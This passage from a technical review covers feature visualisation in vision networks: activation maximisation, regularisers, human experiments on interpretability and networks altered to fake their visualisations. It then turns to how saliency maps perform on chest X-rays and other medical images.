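Experiments with planted shortcuts test maps of which pixels mattered in one image. Activation maximisation answers the other question from the first section, which is what pattern makes a given unit strongly active. Unlike the deconvnet, it doesn't need a photograph. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, until they form a pattern that activates the unit strongly. Many researchers use the term "feature visualisation" only for these synthetic pictures.

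A synthetic picture is made without a photograph, so it cannot copy outlines from one, whereas a deconvnet picture does so through its switches. But optimisation can produce patterns that never occur in photographs, and these may reveal little about how the unit behaves in normal use.

### Climbing from noise to a picture

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They kept the network's weights fixed and looked for the image

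x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for image x, and ‖x‖ is, as before, the length of x. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, as it does for a saliency map, but the computer then uses the gradient to change the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes this update as

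x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats the step until the activation hardly rises any more.

The image's length must be limited because many units respond more strongly to any pattern when its values are larger. For a unit that takes a weighted sum, doubling every pixel doubles the activation, so without a limit there would be no best image. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average length of the training images.

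Consider a unit with the activation 3x₁ + 4x₂, a fixed length of 10 and a step size of 1, starting from the image (10, 0):

```
step      image          activation
0         10.0   0.0        30.0
1          9.6   2.9        40.4
2          8.8   4.8        45.6
3          8.0   6.0        48.0
limit      6.0   8.0        50.0
```

The final image is proportional to the weights, 3 and 4, so for a unit in the first layer the method only returns the filter. It becomes useful in deeper layers.

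Erhan and colleagues tried optimisation on small networks without convolutions, trained without labels on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended with roughly the same pattern. They also showed each pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. They concluded that a single pattern could characterise a unit well.

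### Why the pictures need a regulariser

In a large CNN, the plain method produces an image full of fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, such as the panda image that VGG-16 classified as a busby. They do not fully understand why the speckle forms, but think strides and pooling are partly responsible.

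A strip of seven pixels shows how a stride can cause it. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, so that it stops at three positions:

```
pixel                        1   2   3   4   5   6   7
filter positions covering    1   1   2   1   2   1   1
```

If all the weights and backward signals equal 1, these counts are also the gradient. Gradient ascent then brightens pixels 3 and 5 twice as fast as their neighbours, whatever the unit is supposed to detect, and in two dimensions this produces a checkerboard pattern.

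To suppress such patterns, researchers add a penalty called a regulariser:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R might measure the image's roughness, for example by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much roughness counts. Suppose an image of a dog's ear gives an activation of 10 and has a roughness of 4, while a speckled image gives 14 and has a roughness of 40. The ear scores higher when λ = 0.2, by 9.2 to 6, but the speckled image scores higher when λ = 0.05, by 12 to 9.8. The network is the same in both cases, and nothing in it determines which λ is right.

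A roughness penalty also suppresses genuine edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. They also represented the image as a sum of waves and rescaled the waves so that fine patterns grew more slowly. They could not tell whether this only made the search faster or also changed which image it reached.

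A stronger restriction is to search only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) did this and obtained pictures that look almost real. But as Olah and colleagues point out, a viewer may not be able to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

Researchers have often chosen regularisers for how the resulting images look. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognisable images. Like Zeiler and Fergus's choice of ReLU rule, choosing regularisers this way makes the images more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

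The usual tricks also worked less well on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposed MACO, which keeps the strength of each wave constant and optimises only its phase, or position. Since the phases carry the outlines, the computer can still draw shapes, but it cannot strengthen the fine waves that make up speckle. The paper reports that this works on large modern networks without an image generator. The constraint alone doesn't make a picture look natural, because waves of natural strength in random positions look more like clouds than a photograph.

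More recent methods use image generators again. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network. It describes methods that instead adjust the prompt of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, until the model's output excites the unit. These methods replace the researcher's assumptions about natural images with those built into the diffusion model, so the difficulty that Olah and colleagues described remains.

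Researchers also have to decide which run to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. The run with the highest activation for a face-responsive brain region did not produce the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection instead of activation. This is risky when the aim is to find out what a region responds to, because someone who expects a face will choose the run that looks most like one. Publishing all the runs would avoid the problem.

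### One unit, several patterns

The argument for synthetic images is that they can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Nearly all the photographs that most strongly activate a feather detector will show birds, so a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky. A synthetic image optimised for the same unit needs to contain only feathers.

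However, a single synthetic image can also mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then made several images at once, adding a term to the formula that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

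For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. Erhan and colleagues' finding that one picture characterises a unit evidently doesn't hold for every unit of a large CNN. The extra term can also introduce patterns unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so Olah and colleagues recommend checking the images against photographs.

Results also vary when researchers apply the method to single features found by a sparse autoencoder. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of a diffusion model, one such feature was especially active at three stages of image generation. The synthetic images for two of these stages clearly showed a human figure, but those for the third were plain.

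### Which photograph excites the unit?

If a feature image shows what a unit responds to, people who see it should be able to predict the unit's response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using GoogLeNet and the feature images of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw one photograph that activated a feature map very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

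As an aid, participants saw reference images for the same feature map, either synthetic images or other photographs from the extremes of the map's range. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, but these helped more than the synthetic images did.

| Experiment and reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 participants, nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
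| 23 participants, nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| 23 participants, one strongest only | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

Accuracy was close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images did provide information. But participants were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

The result does not seem to depend on expertise or on an unlucky choice of feature maps. People who knew CNNs did no better than others. Feature maps that the researchers picked because their images seemed easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the gap between synthetic images and photographs is less certain, since it was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other, although the condition was meant to be the same.

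One could object that the comparison favours photographs, because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should show how a network responds to natural images. This is reasonable, but it does not explain how the participants found the right answer. Someone could match a photograph of a bird to nine other birds without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers or beaks. The task therefore does not test the main advantage claimed for synthetic images.

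### Which part of the photograph matters?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict how covering part of an image changes a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and covered part of each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. For a feather detector, this would be the copy in which the feathers remained visible.

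The researchers recruited 323 people online and, in each of five conditions, analysed the answers of 50 who had passed the quality checks. Each person answered 18 questions that counted, and guessing would again be right half the time.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% ± 3 |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% ± 4 |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | between 66% ± 3 and 67% ± 5 |

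The synthetic images helped people answer about one more question correctly in a session of 18, and photographs helped just as much. Simple rules that use no information about the unit came close. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object gave the right answer 63% of the time, and so did choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform area.

The task may be too difficult to show whether some reference images are more informative than others. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the most important patch, brought no improvement, and two of the researchers who had designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants. For many units, the two squares may also have had similar effects, and accuracy tended to rise when the effects differed more. Still, the synthetic images gave people no measurable advantage on the kind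 of question for which researchers had recommended them.

### Are newer and larger networks easier to interpret?

These two experiments used GoogLeNet, for which Olah and colleagues had tuned their method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task with two photographs again to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

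Accuracy was about 80% for every network when the references were photographs, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Accuracy was lower with synthetic images for every network tested with them. Zimmermann and colleagues did not make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound.

Accuracy with synthetic images was highest for GoogLeNet and for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. This version did significantly better than the ordinary ResNet-50. The result fits Olah and colleagues' account of speckle, since a network that resists adversarial examples should have fewer meaningless patterns for gradient ascent to find. Photographs were still much more helpful, even for this network.

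Zimmermann and colleagues first tested participants on the photographs with the most extreme activations. For two versions of ResNet-50, they then repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile. These still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Participants had learned to recognise the extreme cases without understanding how the unit normally behaves. Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations have the same limitation, because they show only the nine strongest activations per feature map.

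Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They repeated it for two networks, keeping the weakly activating reference photographs but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should contain almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could apparently rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references.

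Colin and colleagues argue that the new baselines reverse the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which are 23 and 26.4 points above their new baselines. But the reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 (23 of 40 points) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (26.4 of 46.4 points). By that measure the two are practically equal, which agrees with the 2023 conclusion that the networks hardly differ.

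The flaw also does not explain why photographs beat synthetic images. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, photographs did better even when participants saw no weakly activating references.

Instead of asking participants to choose between two photographs, Colin and colleagues asked them to click where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in words. They used features from sparse autoencoders, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Their results cover 377 participants and six vision transformers. The median clicking score, where 50 is chance, was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models, so the more capable models were again no easier to interpret. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

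These results provide little evidence about synthetic images in particular, because participants saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and their heat maps. The score also depends on a saliency method, because a RISE heat map determined the correct place to click. A second method gave broadly the same ranking.

### Networks altered to show something else

The experiments with people assume that the synthetic image accurately shows what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that violate this assumption. They could make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produce a synthetic image of a donut.

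Their main method relies on the fact that gradient ascent starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of the synthesis. Let F be the activation of the network's feather unit, D that of its donut unit and k a large number. The new unit A then computes

A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

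With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 1 has E = 1, so A = ReLU(8) + ReLU(−99) = 8, the same as the feather unit's output. A noisy image with F = 2 and D = 3 has E = 0, so A = ReLU(−98) + ReLU(3) = 3. Gradient ascent on A from the noisy image increases D and produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues altered GoogLeNet so that they could swap the feature images of every unit in its last layer any way they liked, or make them show the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier used in the alteration occasionally made mistakes.

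Another version needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay at zero for all the training images and switch on only at higher activations. This made the feature visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another technique, which made the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 produce images closer to a Dalmatian. The network still classified about 75% of test images correctly. In the paper's own comparison, the technique changed the images more effectively than the earlier ProxPulse technique and preserved more accuracy.

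These demonstrations matter most for audits. A company that wanted to hide what its network detects could give a regulator an altered version, and the regulator would learn nothing from the synthetic images alone. Showing the network photographs would expose the simple trick with the feather unit, which ignores photographs of donuts. But Geirhos and colleagues note that others have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a unit strongly, too.

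The demonstrations prove much less about a network that nobody has tampered with. Training on photographs does not reward a network for developing a switch that detects gradient ascent, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that deliberate tampering may rarely be plausible. But the tricks exploit a gap between photographs and synthetic images that also exists for unaltered networks. The classifier could tell the two apart 99.5% of the time, and ordinary units respond to synthetic images with activations that no photograph produces. An ordinary network might therefore process the two kinds of image quite differently, even if nobody intended it to.

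### How an unaltered network processes the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made synthetic images for the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and fed these images back through the network. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate mostly the same units in the earlier layers as those photographs do.

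At each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled this correlation so that 1 is the typical value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical value for two photographs of different classes. For example, if those typical values were 0.5 and 0.3, a synthetic image with a correlation of 0.32 would score (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

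The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where the synthetic cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

This is more important evidence than the altered networks, because nobody built the difference into the network. But the conclusion is too broad, since the experiment covers only one network, one way of making the images and the units in the last layer. The method is also supposed to produce some of the difference. Photographs of cats also have sofas, carpets and ordinary lighting in common, which a good feature image leaves out. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as colours may differ, but expect the later layers, which respond to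 parts of objects, to agree.

A useful control would be to cut cats out of photographs, place them on a plain background and run the same test. If these cut-outs also scored close to 0 in the early and middle layers, the missing surroundings would explain much of the result. If they scored well above the synthetic images, the problem would be the synthetic images themselves.

### What the strongest response leaves open

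An optimised image shows where a unit's activation is highest, but a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. A better regulariser could make synthetic images more like photographs, but it would not remove this more basic limitation. Geirhos and colleagues formalise it by asking how well someone could predict a unit's activation for a new image if they knew which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those two activations are.

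If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, guessing the midpoint, 0.5, is never wrong by more than 0.5. They prove that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

Two linear units with two pixels each are enough to show why. Let every pixel lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

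| | Unit 1: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit 2: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the highest activation | both pixels white | both pixels white |
| Image with the lowest activation | both pixels black | both pixels black |
| Highest and lowest activation | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activation when only the first pixel is white | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two units have identical feature images but respond in opposite ways to the last image. Their feature images would differ if the search fixed the length of the image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did. The best image would then be proportional to the weights, so the first pixel would be brighter for unit 1 and the second for unit 2. This works because the units are linear. Two units deep in a ReLU network can still have the same best image and respond differently to all others.

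The guarantee is possible only under strong assumptions, such as that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next. Like the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. However, in the 2023 experiments, synthetic images helped people with the most extreme photographs but hardly at all with slightly less extreme ones, which suggests that people cannot rely on trained networks being more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to suggest what a unit might detect and other methods to confirm it.

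## How saliency maps perform in clinical imaging studies

Most of the experiments so far used photographs of things anyone can recognise, such as birds and dogs. Radiology is a more demanding test for saliency maps. A small nodule can be hard to see, so most viewers can't judge whether a map highlights the right area. However, radiologists can outline the disease, and researchers can compare the maps with those outlines.

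Saliency maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This safeguard works only if the map tends to look wrong when the model is wrong. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that researchers often use Grad-CAM because its maps are easy to visualise, and warns against treating heat maps as proof that a model is safe.

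### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, with outlines of any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The other has 14,863 images, with boxes around areas of pneumonia. For each collection, they trained an Inception v3 network to classify images by whether the condition was present, without using the outlines or boxes.

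They then treated each map as a set of guesses about which pixels show the disease. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring pixels include 40 of the 80 pixels inside an outline. Precision is then 40% and recall is 50%. Repeating this for every possible cut-off and taking the area under the resulting curve gives a single score, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
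| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the known outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them using integrated gradients. It was the only method that did significantly better than the average outline, which is the same for every patient. Arun and colleagues recommend training a network on outlines or boxes if the aim is to locate disease. This is sensible, but such a network doesn't show what a separate classifier used to detect the disease.

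A 2022 analysis led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality or device, and three others marked the same images independently to show how well experts agree. The researchers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion.

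Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a common CNN, generally did best. On average, its maps overlapped the reference outlines 24.0% less than the second group of radiologists' outlines did, and its brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', perhaps because experts disagree about where these hazy areas end.

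Overlap can be misleading, as the result for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers shows. The network detected devices well, ranking a random X-ray with one above a random X-ray without one 96.9% of the time, but the overlap was only 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grad-CAM's low resolution may be part of the reason. For an image 320 pixels wide, DenseNet-121's last feature maps are 10 × 10 grids, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. If a tube is 4 pixels wide and the map highlights a band one cell wide that follows it exactly, the overlap is only 4/32, or 0.125.

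### Random and retrained networks

Arun and colleagues, including Julius Adebayo, also ran the cascading randomisation test on their X-ray networks. A method passed if its maps for the trained and fully random networks were less similar, as measured by SSIM, than 50 random pairs of the trained network's maps. Several earlier tests had no such baseline.

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, while integrated gradients and XRAI failed on both. The plain gradient and the two smoothed methods passed only on pneumonia. This seems to contradict the 2018 results, in which guided backpropagation failed and the gradient passed.

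The contradiction is weaker than it appears. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation scored 0.355 against a limit of 0.359, and the gradient scored 0.250 against 0.239. A different choice of 50 pairs could easily have reversed both results. Guided backpropagation also stayed above its limit until the randomisation reached the lowest layer, which agrees with the mathematical finding that later layers hardly affect its maps. In 2018, the bug that Sixt and colleagues reported would have hidden any change in the early layers.

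To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained a second Inception v3 network for each task and compared its maps with those of the first. XRAI did best, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax. But its maps were more similar between a trained network and one with random weights, with an SSIM of 0.814. This is probably largely because XRAI takes its regions from the X-ray. XRAI still located the disease better with trained weights than with random ones.

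Low repeatability is not necessarily a fault, since equally accurate networks may rely on different signs of disease.

### Is the map wrong, or does the network use something else?

A map may miss a radiologist's outline because it is unfaithful to the network, or because it faithfully shows that the network relies on something outside the outline. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, and a network can learn to recognise the tube, much of which may lie outside the outline. Arun and colleagues mention this possibility and add that signs of a portable X-ray machine may suggest a hospitalised patient, who may be more likely to have pneumonia.

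Good overlap is also ambiguous, because the average outline overlaps the disease fairly well despite containing no information about any network. In the pneumonia experiment, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients matched the boxes about equally well with trained and random weights, and the two smoothed methods did better with random weights. The overlap scores for all four methods are therefore weak evidence of what the trained network used.

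To resolve the ambiguity, an experimenter has to change the image and observe the network's response. More outlines or a better measure of overlap would not resolve it. If a map highlights an area outside the radiologist's outline, the experimenter can cover the highlighted area in one copy of the X-ray and the outlined area in another, then compare the disease scores.

| Effect on the disease score | Covering the highlighted area lowers it | Covering the highlighted area does not |
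|---|---|---|
| Covering the outline lowers it | The network uses both areas, and the map misses one | The map is unfaithful |
| Covering the outline does not | The network uses something outside the outline, and the map shows it | Either area may be enough alone, or the network uses neither |

In the last case, the experimenter would need to cover both areas together. The experimenter also needs to test a random control area of similar size and, as the breast MRI study showed, choose the filling carefully. Planted shortcuts avoid some of these problems but can't show what an existing hospital model relies on.

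In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) used 2,613 ultrasound scans of 113 people to study a network that detects muscle-related back pain. They hid one of six tissue layers at a time in each scan and measured the change in the network's output. Hiding the deep fascial membrane, a sheet of connective tissue, had a larger average effect than hiding the muscle (0.420 against 0.279). If a heat map had highlighted this membrane, a specialist expecting to see muscle might have dismissed it as wrong.

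The experiment shows what the network relies on but doesn't establish what causes the pain. Zeng and colleagues also report that their method beat Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on deletion and insertion tests. Those tests removed or restored whole tissue layers, which favoured their method because it ranks layers by hiding them.

The study's randomisation check is also unconvincing. With random weights, the average effect of hiding a layer in the scan fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845. An untrained network's output may hardly respond to any change in the scan, so the effects could shrink this much even if the ranking of the layers did not depend on training.

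### Can a map warn of an error at a new hospital?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, asked the more practical question of whether a classifier's heat map helps to show if a finding it reports is wrong. Researchers can test this without knowing what information the classifier uses.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. They tested both networks on 21,834 X-rays of other patients there, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 decisions in total. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, with some errors, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays.

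Both networks still ranked X-rays well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds chosen at the NIH often failed there. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. Between 47% and 66% of positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to one number, which they call anatomical enrichment:

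E = share of the map's total importance inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

E is the share of a saliency map's importance that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest fills. If 80% of the importance falls inside a chest that fills half the image, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. The researchers expected E to be higher for correct findings than for wrong ones.

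They compared enrichment with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for that finding. The table shows the probability that a random correct finding scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Grad-CAM produced the maps.

| Hospital | DenseNet-121, confidence | DenseNet-121, enrichment | ViT-B/16, confidence | ViT-B/16, enrichment |
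|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

Confidence was only a modest guide, but it was better than enrichment in every case. The main test was whether enrichment added anything to confidence. Chapagai and colleagues used half of the NIH test patients to fit two formulas. The first combined the network's confidence with how much its prediction changed when they mirrored the X-ray, and the second also included enrichment. On the remaining NIH patients and at the other hospitals, adding enrichment changed the scores by between −0.023 and +0.005. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital.

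The largest loss occurred with DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, findings with higher enrichment were slightly more often wrong than others at the same confidence, so high enrichment lowered the formula's estimate that a finding was correct. In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign that the finding was correct. Refitting the formula with Hanoi labels corrected the direction of this adjustment but brought no clear improvement.

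This reversal probably has more to do with the mix of findings than with the maps. At the NIH, DenseNet-121's median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lungs. In Hanoi, the network reported infiltration 195 times, but only 58 X-rays had that label, so at least 137 of the reports were wrong. Many errors with low enrichment make high enrichment look like a sign of correctness, even if enrichment can't distinguish right from wrong reports of infiltration. Consistent with this, the median score for individual findings was close to chance at both hospitals (0.51 and 0.53).

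Enrichment is a crude measure of whether a map looks right. A map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right one can score as highly as a correct map, though a radiologist would notice the mistake. The study therefore shows that a map concentrated on the chest is no reason to trust a finding, but a more detailed comparison with anatomy might still reveal some errors. LIME and SHAP gave similar results on a smaller set of X-rays, but Chapagai and colleagues also reduced those maps to an enrichment score.

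Enrichment was more useful for findings that the network had missed. After refitting with local labels, it improved their detection by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. But a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays for the refitting, and Chapagai and colleagues argue that such labels are better used to adjust the thresholds.

### A faithful map of a wrong decision

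Grad-CAM's failure to flag errors does not mean that its maps were unfaithful. DenseNet-121 averages each of its last feature maps and then takes a weighted sum of the averages to get the class score. For a network like this, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of a map M whose values satisfy

sum of M over all cells = number of cells × (class score − bias)

If a map has 100 cells and the class score is 2 above the bias, the cell values add up to 200, wherever the evidence lies. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map therefore breaks down the network's last step exactly. If the network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for a lesion, a faithful map highlights the shadow, which looks like a plausible place for a lesion.

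The same formula helps to interpret poor overlap. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The last step can't cause this gap, except through the missing negative values. But each cell in the last feature maps collects information from a wide area of the X-ray, so a bright cell doesn't show exactly which pixels the network used. Finding out whether the network relied on pixels outside the outline or the map put the bright point in the wrong place still requires changing the image.

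Chapagai and colleagues also ran a randomisation check on 200 NIH X-rays. Randomising the weights of the final classification layer reduced the rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16. When they also randomised the last block of layers, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154. They conclude that the maps depend on what the networks learned.

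The maps passed the sanity check when the final layer was randomised, but this check is not demanding. For DenseNet-121, new final weights turn the map into a random mixture of the same feature maps, so a correlation near zero with the original map is expected. The study did not randomise the earlier layers or test LIME and SHAP. The maps also did not help to detect wrong findings.

### What doctors make of the maps

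Chapagai and colleagues did not show the maps to radiologists, so their study can't establish whether doctors would notice errors that enrichment missed. Studies with doctors have more often measured trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging with various kinds of explanation. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven studies, 70% of the pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust.

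More trust is useful only if the explanations help doctors tell good predictions from bad ones, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, and another in which clinicians' readings were no better with saliency maps than with the model's prediction alone. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. Maps also gave people little protection against a faulty network in the laboratory experiments with dog breed classifiers.

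*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested saliency methods on brain tumour scans and chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Several methods, including Grad-CAM and XRAI, consistently produced maps that seemed to match known anatomy and signs of disease. But on one of the study's two numerical measures, random masks sometimes did better than established methods.

To test the safeguard directly, researchers could give radiologists at a new hospital the classifier's findings, with heat maps for a random half of the cases. They could then compare how many wrong findings and how many correct ones the radiologists rejected with and without the maps. A third group of cases, with maps taken from other patients, would show whether any benefit came from the map's content or just from the extra time spent looking at the X-ray.
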